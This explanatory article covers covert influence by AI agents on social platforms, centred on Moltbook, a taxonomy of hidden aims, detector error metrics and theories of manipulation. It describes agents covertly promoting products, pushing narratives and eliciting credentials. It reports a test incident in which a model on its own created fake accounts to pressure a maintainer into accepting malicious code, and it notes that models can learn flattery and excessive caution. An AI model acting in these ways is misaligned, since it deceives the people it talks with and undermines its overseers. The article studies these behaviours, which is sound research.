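# Covert influence by AI agents on social platforms: product promotion, political persuasion, spam and the extraction of information

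## AI agents on social platforms and what they can hide

Covert influence by AI agents is the use of automated accounts that can write and reply like a person to change what others believe or do, while hiding something readers would want to know about the account. Some accounts recommend a product or push a political line. Others fill a community with spam or try to get other participants to reveal information. Automated accounts have been on social media for well over a decade, but only large language models made it cheap to run accounts that can converse on almost any subject. Moltbook, the first widely noticed network meant only for such accounts, opened in January 2026.

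### How an agent takes part in a forum

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues, so it can answer a question or complete an argument. By itself it only produces text. It has no accounts and cannot open a web page. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can read, post and act with little human input. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and writes its instructions. The operator usually also supplies a persona, the invented identity under which the agent posts.

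Suppose an operator sells electronic monitors for beehives and runs an agent on a beekeeping forum as "Dana, 41, keeps six hives, suspicious of gadgets". A timer starts a program that requests the newest threads from the forum's server and adds them to the model's input, along with the operator's instructions and any notes saved from earlier visits. The model first outputs a decision to reply to the thread about winter losses and skip the one about honey prices, then generates the reply in Dana's voice. The program posts the reply and checks that the forum has accepted it. It then saves a note to a file for the next visit, perhaps that Dana has now mentioned weighing her hives, and goes idle until the timer fires again.

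The instructions given to real agents are also fairly simple. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a set of agents on Moltbook: fetch the 25 newest posts, find three of interest, comment on them, upvote whatever is interesting, and follow any other agent after upvoting its content several times. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the general pattern as a cycle of perception, planning, memory and action.

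An AI agent on a forum bases its replies on both the forum's threads and its operator's instructions. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the platform observes the content an agent generates but never the instructions behind it. An operator can therefore give an agent a hidden aim simply by adding a sentence to instructions that no reader will see.

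### Three things an operator can hide

Dana's operator hides three separate facts at once: that the speaker is an AI, who is behind it, and what it is for. Any one of these can stay hidden while the other two are visible.

In the first example, an AI agent writes every post for the account "Fernhill Tourist Office" on a hiking forum. According to its profile, the office runs the account to attract visitors to the local trails. Readers assume that an employee writes the posts. The operator and the aim are public, and only the use of an AI agent is hidden.

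An account in a city's discussion group might have a profile that reads "I am an AI and I argue for the new stadium". This tells readers that the account is an AI and which side it takes, but not that the construction firm bidding for the contract pays for it.

In the last example, a software company runs an account labeled "AI helper, operated by Brightwell Backup" that gives good answers to questions about lost files. The company has also instructed it to find out, in passing, which competing product each person uses and when the subscription runs out, and to send that information to the sales team. People can see that they are talking to an AI and who operates it, but not that it is gathering sales information from them.

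*Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep* (2017) had already treated imitation of human behaviour and harmfulness as separate dimensions, because a helpful account can be as human-like as a harmful one, or more so. *When Detection Fails* (2025) makes a related point about fake grassroots campaigns. The opinion in each post need not be false, since the deception is in making the posts look like the views of a crowd. A perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore expose the tourist office, which is arguably the least worrying of the three accounts, but it would reveal nothing about the stadium and the backup company that readers couldn't already learn from their profiles. Requiring every AI account to carry a label would have the same limitation.

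### Astroturfing and scripted bots

Hiding a sponsor is much older than software. Astroturfing means organising a campaign so that it looks like the spontaneous view of ordinary people, and social bots automated it. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defined these bots as algorithms that automatically produce content and interact with humans on social media, trying to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. Early bots mostly just posted, and they posted so much that they were easy to spot. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University caught thousands by creating Twitter accounts that published gibberish and looking at who followed them. Bots were already being used in politics by then. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) counts among their first political uses a smear campaign that a small network of automated accounts ran against a candidate in the 2010 special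 election in Massachusetts. For Ferrara and colleagues, the new danger was that bots could give the false impression that many people endorse a claim, whether or not the claim is accurate. In one case they describe, a bot campaign created the appearance of a sustained discussion about a technology company called Cynk. Trading algorithms detected the discussion and bought the stock, and the company's market value rose 200-fold, to 5 billion dollars, before trading stopped.

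Most of these programs could not converse. They worked from keyword rules or, as *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) recounts, from Markov chains, which choose each word based on the few words before it. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) notes that malicious bots of that period typically could not interact in a general way or vary their responses much. They could post a slogan in a thread but had little to say when somebody objected. A language model can answer repeated objections, in a different voice for each account. According to Pierri's *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders* (2025), it can also create realistic fake profiles at scale and imitate the tone of people the reader trusts. An early example was "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write human-like posts (analysis by Yang and Menczer, cited in *AgentRob*, 2026).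 Pierri concedes that researchers lack reliable methods for measuring how much such accounts shift opinion.

### Moltbook

Much of the recent evidence about how AI agents interact with each other comes from one site, Moltbook. It works like Reddit, with members posting in topic communities (called submolts), replying in threads, and voting posts up or down. The members are supposed to be AI agents. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) described their human creators as watching from the sidelines. Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying the site. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

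The site is large but well past its peak. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected from 184,909 active agents between 27 January and 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. By October, agents were still publishing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new active agents were joining daily.

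Files written by people set an agent's conduct on Moltbook. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the operator's machine. The operator's files, usually called SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, set the agent's beliefs and personality, its posting routine, and what it retains between sessions. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls the result "delegated agency" and compares the agents to directed personas. The platform supplies the other files. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing Moltbook's skill file adds an instruction to the agent's routine to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it.

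Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the platform's files over 40 days and compared them with the agents' behaviour. Hard limits on posting changed behaviour at once. Advice such as staying on topic had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Claims about what agents "spontaneously" do on Moltbook therefore need care, since a habit that looks like culture may come from an instruction in a file.

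It is also unclear whether agents wrote the posts. Within days of Moltbook's launch, the cloud-security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each, and that a person could publish as an "agent" with a basic web request. The site had no way to check, and Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher, told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

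Moltbook has since added a test meant to keep humans out, a word problem in garbled text with a five-minute limit. 10a Labs points out that a person can still pass by solving it by hand or giving it to a language model. The test also led to the brief suspension of eudaemon_0, an account that *Autoreflection* (2026) describes as almost certainly automated because it produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 48% of the gaps between its comments were shorter than five seconds.

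The best-known attempt to measure human involvement uses the timing of posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, while a person prompting it makes the intervals irregular. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. By that rule, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral themes that Li traced, including claims of machine consciousness and a crustacean religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

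As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which every agent needed new credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is weaker support than it looks, because a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts. Li also interprets the episode inconsistently, writing later that the timer-driven agents resumed before human operators re-engaged. Li concedes that irregular timing can have other causes, such as the personality written into an agent or technical trouble with the machine that hosts it.

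*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that 15–20% of active posters were under some human steering and that most of the rest were fully autonomous. That estimate rests partly on what profiles disclose, so it would miss owners who chose not to disclose their involvement, and it covers only the 4,217 agents left after a mass of automated posts was removed. The two studies also measure slightly different things. A person may type a post, tell the agent to write one on a given subject, or write a personality file once and never look at it again, and "human-influenced" can cover most of that range. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) treats the ambiguity as inherent in the site's design, which seems right. The only firm findings are that a few owners held very many accounts and that people could post as agents.

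A post that tricks another agent into revealing a password does the same harm whether a person or an agent wrote it. Uncertain authorship therefore limits what Moltbook can show about covert influence less than its audience does. The site's readers are mostly other agents, so researchers can use it to study what operators attempt and how easily their instructions stay hidden, but not how people respond.

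### Measuring a detector's mistakes

When Moltbook's test suspended eudaemon_0, it made one of the two mistakes open to any detector, which can flag an account it should have left alone or pass one it should have caught. Four standard figures describe how often each happens. Imagine a forum with 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are covert agents, and a detector with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
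|---|---|---|---|
| Covert agents | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless accounts | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All accounts | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are covert agents, here 40 of 59, or 0.68. Recall is the share of covert agents that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73 in this case. It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high score by flagging every account. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that the detector flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%.

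Even a 2 per cent false positive rate produces many false alarms when most accounts are harmless. On a forum of 10,000 accounts with the same 50 covert agents among them, the same detector still finds 40 agents but now flags 199 harmless accounts. Its precision drops to 0.17 and its F1 to 0.28. Covert agents may well be rare on a given platform, so a score from a test set in which they are common can greatly overstate a detector's performance there. Ferrara and colleagues called false positives the worst type of error for a social media service, because it would rather miss a bot than suspend a real user by mistake.

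F1 also does not show how many harmless agents a detector wrongly flags, which a wrongly suspended user would want to know. For example, readers cannot work out this number from the composite F1 scores that Al-Lawati and colleagues report for their detector, which are 0.736 on agents similar to those used to calibrate it and 0.684 on less familiar ones.

Calculating any of the four figures requires the correct label for every account in the test. Al-Lawati and colleagues had these labels because their test agents had been assigned intents. Nobody has them for a live platform, which is why Li's percentages come without an error rate.

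## Five aims an agent may have, and the cases that blur them

Al-Lawati and colleagues gave their test agents aims from a list of five. One is to take part honestly in a discussion. Each of the other four combines a goal with a way of hiding it.

| Aim | What the agent does | How it comes across |
|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | Takes part in the discussion on its own terms | As what it is, since it has no hidden agenda |
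| Covert promotion | Steers readers toward a product, a service or something else the agent benefits from | As ordinary content, never as promotion |
| Narrative pushing | Pushes an ideological or political agenda | As even-handed |
| Elicitation | Prompts others to reveal information, such as keys, credentials or configuration, or to perform actions | As routine |
| Spam | Posts irrelevant or unsolicited content with no relation to the community, such as filler, engagement bait and repeated links or keywords | As helpful |

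The paper's own name for covert promotion is "subtle promotion". It counts organic contribution as benign and the other four as malicious.

Dana, the invented beekeeper who posts for a maker of hive monitors, could have any of these aims. If she mentions in a thread about winter losses that a monitor saved two of her hives, that is covert promotion. If a pesticide lobby runs her instead, and she explains, like someone who has weighed both sides, why new limits on spraying will ruin small farms, she is pushing a narrative. In both cases she is trying to change what readers do or think. In elicitation she is trying to get information from them, as when she asks which password other members left on their monitors "because mine keeps resetting". She is spamming if she posts the same link to cheap phone cases in forty threads.

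An operator could also set up a Dana who only talks about bees. This classification would count her posts as organic contributions. Members of a real beekeeping forum might well feel deceived if they learned that she is not a person and has never kept bees. The classification has no category for that deception because it comes from Moltbook, where every user is supposed to be an AI.

Spam is defined by whether a post belongs in the community, while the other aims are defined by the agent's purpose. This caused trouble in the researchers' experiment, where they used a language model to check that each test agent fitted both its aim and its community. The check rejected most of the spam agents, because spam by definition does not fit the community, so the researchers had to generate more without requiring them to fit. When they later needed to state spam's purpose, they described it as posting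 "the same handful of largely irrelevant offers" as often as possible, which sounds much like selling.

### How the list was made

Al-Lawati and colleagues first took a broad set of candidate aims from earlier research on online moderation: inform, socialize, self-present, persuade and deceive. They then sampled posts from seven Moltbook communities. Two were general-purpose (m/general and m/blesstheirhearts), and five were about technology or money (m/tech, m/coding, m/trading, m/crypto and m/usdc).

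A language model, GPT-5-mini, read the posts in two passes. In the first, it acted as a strict moderator, deciding whether each post should be approved for its community and explaining why in a few sentences. In the second, it read an account's whole history in one community, together with those explanations, and grouped the posts into clusters that seemed to share a purpose. It assigned each cluster one or more of the candidate intents, judged whether the cluster was malicious, and guessed what instructions had produced it. It was prompted to watch for accounts that started with harmless posts and then changed direction, and to call a cluster malicious only if the pattern clearly suggested intentional manipulation.

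People checked a sample from each pass. Human annotators then reviewed the clusters, kept the behaviours that appeared across communities, and replaced the general candidates with the five aims in the table. This made the list much more useful to a moderator, because "persuade" covers both a disguised advertisement and a disguised political argument, and "deceive" could apply to nearly anything worth removing.

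The derivation has some weaknesses. Nobody saw the sampled accounts' real instructions, so the aims describe what the posts appeared to be for. The paper does not report how many posts the sample contained or how often the annotators agreed. None of the seven communities was about politics. The researchers used m/politics only later, as a setting for new test agents that they generated from the finished list. Sampling health forums or neighbourhood groups might have produced a different set of aims.

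### Cases on the border

A beekeeper who loves her hive monitor might ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a review, then post it under her own name. In *The Influence Evolution*, Muñoz and Pericàs Riera (2025) found that influencers had been using AI since at least 2023 for jobs such as correcting grammar, translating and structuring scripts. They place the uses of AI on social media along two scales, how much a human controls the account and how openly it operates. The beekeeper is at the human end of the first scale. Her review is an organic contribution, because she believes what it says and gains nothing if somebody buys the monitor. If the manufacturer sends her a free monitor in return for another review and she doesn't disclose it, the second review is covert promotion, even if the wording is identical.

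An agent that openly argues for its owner's politics is harder to place. Its profile might read "I am an AI and I post in support of my owner's party". This is not narrative pushing, which requires the agent to sound even-handed. The paper is inconsistent about whether such an agent is organic. The definition in the table requires only that the agent have no hidden agenda, and this agent has none. But the description that Al-Lawati and colleagues gave to the model that scores agents' answers also says that an organic agent has "no outside objective", and this agent has one. It seems best to treat open advocacy as a separate aim, missing from the list. A community may still decide to exclude such agents, but that would be a rule about advocacy rather than deception.

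Commercial and political aims can also coincide. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 messages opposing them. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the messages to CiviClick, which sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the consultant who hired CiviClick is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied: two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive denies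 that the firm used AI in this campaign, so it may not be a case of AI influence.

But a heater manufacturer could have an AI agent post the same arguments on a local forum. The posts would be covert promotion if classified by who gains, but narrative pushing if classified by what readers are being urged to do, which is to oppose a rule. Neither definition fits very well, since the posts would recommend no product and wouldn't pretend to be balanced. They would, however, hide the manufacturer's name. A moderator can usually tell what readers are being urged to do but not who profits, so the first is the more practical basis for a label. The sponsor can be recorded separately once someone identifies it.

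A repeated off-topic link that also sells something can properly be labelled both spam and promotion, because spam is defined by relevance and promotion by purpose. If Dana posts a link to a hive monitor where somebody has asked about monitors, the link is relevant and the only objection is her hidden interest. If she posts it in a thread about honey cake, and then in thirty more like it, both labels apply. The detector that Al-Lawati and colleagues built could assign only one label, and it mostly misclassified spam as organic contribution or promotion.

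A survey question may be the hardest case, because every question prompts somebody to reveal something. "How many hives do you keep, and are they insured?" is a normal thing for one beekeeper to ask another. An insurance broker could ask the same question to prepare for sales calls, and the undisclosed use of the answers would make it elicitation. The examples in the definition (keys, credentials and configuration) are things an agent might give away. On a forum for people, the equivalent would more often be an employer, an illness or a home address, which people often reveal in ordinary conversation.

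In all of these cases, the agent carries out the aim of a person or company. An agent can also hide an aim that nobody gave it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone, and the institute found no resulting harm. The behaviour fits the definition of elicitation, which includes prompting others to act, but a moderator who obtained the agent's instructions would have found no instruction to deceive.

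### Sorting by actor, behaviour and content

Before AI agents arrived, disinformation researchers divided the field differently. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, separates who is behind a campaign, which techniques make it look bigger than it is, and what its posts contain. She observed that the American public had mostly worried about actors, such as Russian trolls, while technology companies worried about behaviour and governments about content. She also argued that each calls for different expertise. Finding actors requires cybersecurity skills, for instance, while consumer protection experts may be better placed to deal with deceptive behaviour.

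False content, the coordination behind it and the identity of those responsible often come to light at different times. In September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax. It later became clear that the accounts were working together to create the impression of a local panic. The platforms and the US government confirmed only some years after that that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had run the accounts.

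This scheme lets a platform act without knowing what a campaign is for. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it did so because they had coordinated through fake accounts, not because of what they posted. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs among the posts. All three parts of the scheme still need checking, because *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that one of them may be authentic within a manipulative campaign. For example, paid accounts can amplify a true article.

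Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes distribution as a fourth element of the scheme. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) instead favours DISARM, a framework that divides an operation into phases and each phase into tactics and techniques.

None of this distinguishes a seller from a propagandist if both use the same kind of fake accounts. Elicitation is also easy to miss, because one account behaving normally can do it by asking a question that contains nothing harmful. Laws have sometimes had to specify the aim. California's bot law, which François quotes, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them, but only where the purpose is to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Those two purposes roughly match covert promotion and narrative pushing. The law doesn't mention collecting information,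 and it apparently wouldn't cover a bot that argued against a heater rule before a regulator.

### Sorting by hidden intention in model output

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes ten "hidden intentions", which are covert agendas in the text a language model produces for its own user that can steer what the user believes or does. Two of them closely match aims on the Moltbook list. One is commercial manipulation, which would include a cooking assistant that mentions a particular brand of appliance without disclosing the sponsorship. The other is political manipulation, which means favouring an ideology while appearing impartial.

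The other eight are strategic vagueness, authority bias, excessive caution (which the paper calls "safetyism"), simulated consensus, unsafe coding practices, selective personalisation, emotional manipulation, and disinformation and bias. The paper attaches a "manipulation goal" to each, but several of them look more like methods than goals. An agent posting a disguised advertisement could claim expertise it lacks, say that "most people" have already switched, and play on the reader's fears. The post would then show four of the ten intentions, although its only goal is to make a sale.

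The ten intentions also have no close counterpart to elicitation or spam, understandably, since a chatbot's user starts the conversation and there is no community for the reply to be irrelevant to. But this scheme deals much better with aims that nobody chose. Srivastav and colleagues stress that hidden intentions can arise by accident in training, for example when a model that people have rewarded for agreeable answers learns to flatter them. To show that all ten occur in real systems, they wrote five prompts for each intention and tried them on three models. Every model produced at least one matching answer. This shows that such outputs exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring them out.

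The list of five aims is the more useful starting point for accounts on a social platform because it separates an agent's aim from its methods. The actor and behaviour categories then help with what the list leaves out, especially who the sponsor is and whether several accounts are working together.

### Objections to sorting by aim

Any list of aims assumes that somebody can find out what an agent's aim is. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* that intent is a person's state of mind rather than a feature of content, and that the person who writes a post may intend one thing and the person who shares it another. Software that looks only at the text does badly even in simple cases. The classifier ToxicBert, for example, mistakes a joke about killing a housemate over dirty dishes for a threat.

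Courts convict people despite the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues explain that courts look for evidence of intent, which can be either purpose, meaning that the person wanted the result, or knowledge, meaning that they were aware it would probably follow and didn't care. For AI, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests inferring intention from what the designer or user wanted, from what the product is for, or from effects that somebody should have foreseen.

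An AI agent's aim may be easier to establish than a person's, because the operator has often written it down. The platform can't see those instructions, but the company that hosts the language model receives them with every request. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose planting distinctive content where a suspect agent will read it. The company could then search its logs for that content, which would identify the account behind the agent. This method can't identify an operator who runs a model on their own machine. Another option is to question the agent directly, as Al-Lawati and colleagues do.

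Written instructions don't show an agent's aim when the agent arrived at it by itself, as in the AISI test. For such cases, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites a definition of intent that doesn't require the system to have a mind. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four things to examine, alongside incentives, covertness and harm, so the inquiry can continue even when intent is uncertain.

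A second objection is that the list of five aims is closed. Al-Lawati and colleagues concede this, and their method assigns any new kind of malicious behaviour to whichever of the five fits best. An agent that sets out to harass one member until she leaves would have to be labelled as something other than harassment. Srivastav and colleagues avoid the problem by calling their ten categories "not a closed set", but a test needs a fixed list of right answers.

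*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the add-on packages that give agents new abilities, offers some evidence of how much a fixed list misses. It used a language model to sort 163,754 deviations in these packages by intent, using a planned list of 36 categories that included a branch for ambiguous cases. The model added three labels, for undisclosed referral income, undisclosed billing and deceptive promotion, which covered only 27 deviations, or 0.016%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the true share of misfits is probably higher, because a model given a list will tend to use it. A list of five categories also leaves more room for misfits than one of 36.

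One post, or one agent, can also serve two aims. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) warns that a single malicious operator on Moltbook could use the same coordinated accounts to extract information and to manipulate finances. While building their list of aims, Al-Lawati and colleagues allowed for such overlap by letting an account belong to several clusters and a cluster have several intents, but their finished system gives each agent exactly one aim. The system divides 100% confidence among the five aims, so an even split between promotion and elicitation could mean either that the agent is doing both or that the system can't distinguish which one it is doing.

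The last objection is that harmless instructions can have harmful effects, a problem Al-Lawati and colleagues also leave for future work. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent that a company has told to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty works well, and escalates to harassment the company never wanted. Similarly, an agent can read a disguised advertisement and repeat its recommendation in good faith. *When Agents Talk* describes this kind of misplaced trust as the main danger on Moltbook, where it lets a few people affect the behaviour of many agents without their owners' knowledge.

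An aim and an effect are separate facts, and a moderator may need to know only the effect, since the customers need the messages to stop whatever the company intended. The aim matters for deciding how to treat the operator. Here the legal idea of knowledge is useful again, because what the operator knows can change over time. If the company reads the complaints and leaves the agent running, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

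## What counts as harm when influence is hidden

An agent's aim does not determine how much harm it does. Suppose Dana, the invented beekeeper, recommends a hive monitor made by the company that created her to a beginner named Tom. Tom was already about to buy that model. He pays 200 dollars for one, and it works well. A year later he learns that the company's AI agent wrote the post, and he is annoyed, though he has lost nothing.

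Tom's annoyance makes sense if harm can mean three different things:

- A wrong is treatment that a person can fairly object to, whatever came of it. Tom may have this complaint.
- A loss leaves a person worse off in money, time, health or privacy. If the monitor had failed in January and Tom's bees had died, he would have suffered one.
- Shared damage makes a discussion less useful to the people who rely on it, including forum members who never read Dana's post.

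Each kind of harm can occur without the others. A member who honestly recommends a monitor that turns out to be faulty causes a loss but wrongs nobody. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between "process harms", which come from how a system persuades, and "outcome harms", which come from what people then do. In one of its examples, an AI uses sound reasons to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet and the person develops an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm without a process harm. Shared damage is a separate category because it can affect people whom nobody tried to persuade.

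### The argument that Tom was wronged

The case for saying that hidden influence wrongs people even when it costs them nothing is short:

1. Listeners are entitled to weigh a speaker's interests when they decide how far to believe what they hear.
2. A speaker who hides an aim prevents them from doing this.
3. The hidden aim therefore bypasses the listener's judgement, and that is a wrong in itself.

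Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known account of why hidden influence is harmful in *Online Manipulation*, where they define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. When people know that somebody wants them to do something, they weigh that fact with their other considerations, and the decision stays theirs. A manipulated person doesn't know why they acted, whereas even someone who gives in to a threat does. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation therefore damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons, and they consider this damage a deeper harm than any loss of money.

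One difficulty is that nobody knows everything that influences them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct, and that an influence counts as hidden when it violates them. Smokers assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to get people to switch from cigarettes to alcohol, smokers would rightly feel manipulated. Members of a beekeeping forum similarly assume that someone who describes her hives really keeps bees and is not selling anything.

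*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that the theory still has to specify what must be hidden. If undeclared use of AI were enough, the tourist office that openly promotes its trails through an AI agent would be manipulating hikers. A reasonable limit is to count only hidden facts that would change how much weight a sensible reader gives the post. The sponsor and the aim usually qualify. The use of AI qualifies when the post depends on experience that only a person could have, as Dana's stories about her hives do.

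Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, notes that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are commonly called manipulative although the target can see exactly what is happening. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knowingly gives in to such pressure has still made the decision. The dispute has little bearing on covert agents, but any objection to an openly labelled AI that nags members into buying monitors would need grounds other than hidden influence.

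The weakest step is the claim that a hidden aim "bypasses" judgement. Tom read the post, thought about it and chose. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that manipulation normally relies on the target making a choice and so doesn't take the choice away. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a direct reply to Susser and colleagues, similarly argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, and that anyone who says it reduced autonomy in a given case needs empirical evidence. These objections seem right about the word "bypasses", but most of the complaint remains. The operator deliberately hid a fact that Tom would have used, and Tom can object to that even if he chose autonomously.

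Other theories support the same complaint for different reasons. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, first describes manipulation broadly as a way of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. In his more exact theory, from 2025, manipulation works by inducing a mistake and is bad because mistakes are bad. The mistake may be a false belief, an unfitting emotion, or too much attention to something that matters little. Tom's mistake was to take Dana for a disinterested beekeeper, and it was a mistake even though the monitor was good.

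Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not a wrong of its own, and that a manipulator who wrongs someone does so by infringing some other right. One difficulty is that, for every clear case of wrongful manipulation, she has to name a right that people have independent reason to accept. If she is correct, agents with hidden aims may wrong people in different ways. A disguised advertisement might infringe a right against deception, while an agent that coaxes out a home address might infringe a right to privacy.

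### Anonymous speakers

Suppose a nurse posts anonymously that her hospital reuses disposable equipment. Her readers can't weigh her interests, and for all they know she has a grudge. If audiences were entitled to know every speaker's interests, she would be wronging her readers, and it is hard to believe that she is.

Her readers, unlike Dana's, can see that something is missing and can hold back some of their trust. Dana's readers don't know there is anything to ask, because her persona gives them a false answer. The entitlement is therefore narrower than the argument first suggests. Listeners are entitled not to be misled about a speaker's interests, but they may not be entitled to learn what those interests are.

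An account can also mislead people by not saying who runs it. An account with an empty profile might post "bought this monitor, love it" on a forum where nearly everyone is a hobbyist. Readers will assume a customer wrote it, and a seller who posts it exploits that assumption. The same words would mislead few people on a trade board where everybody expects vendors to post.

Some false personas are also defensible. A dissident who would be jailed for speaking under her own name might pose as a shopkeeper from another town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of excusing manipulation. In a game that involves bluffing, the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply, so a bluff isn't wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has a strong enough reason to outweigh the wrong, but should still use an honest method if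 one would work. The dissident's case resembles the interrogator's, because speaking openly would be better if it were safe. A company selling hive monitors doesn't have this excuse, because it can speak openly at very little risk.

### Good arguments from a hidden source

Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight. Her friends learn that she plans to spend the evening drinking. Without telling her why, they share articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing she will probably see them. She reads them and stays sober. Susser and colleagues conclude that her friends manipulated her, even though she agrees that the decision was better.

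This verdict is hard to accept. The scenario gives no reason to doubt the articles, and she could check them. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which seems to describe what the friends did. The mistake that Noggle's theory requires is also hard to find. If Dana posts a link to a public study of winter losses, a reader can assess the study without knowing who Dana is.

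Few forum posts can be judged without trusting the author. A reader who sees "The monitor saved two of my hives" has only the speaker's word for it, so a hidden interest matters a great deal. A post can also be unfair in what it selects, even if every statement in it is true. An agent working for a pesticide lobby could cite only accurate studies and leave out all the ones that favour limits on spraying. Readers who knew about the lobby would look for the missing studies, but they have no reason to if they believe the author has weighed both sides. The objection to hidden aims is therefore only as strong as the post's reliance on trust, including trust that the author has not left out the other side.

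### Readers who would not have cared

Tom would have bought the monitor anyway, so on some theories nobody manipulated him. The political theorist Robert Goodin, for example, holds that influence is manipulation only if it goes against what the target would otherwise have wanted. Susser and colleagues reject this condition because they think the wrong lies in interfering with a decision, whatever its result. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

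A different reader might learn the truth and not mind. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a book, in most conditions with a chatbot's help, and then chose whether to keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one-seventh.

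Most people stood by their choice, but they may still have minded. Keeping a book shows only that the person still thought it was worth more than a dollar, and some had picked a book that nobody was promoting. The fall was just as large among people who had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels from the start, so it can't be a reaction to concealment alone.

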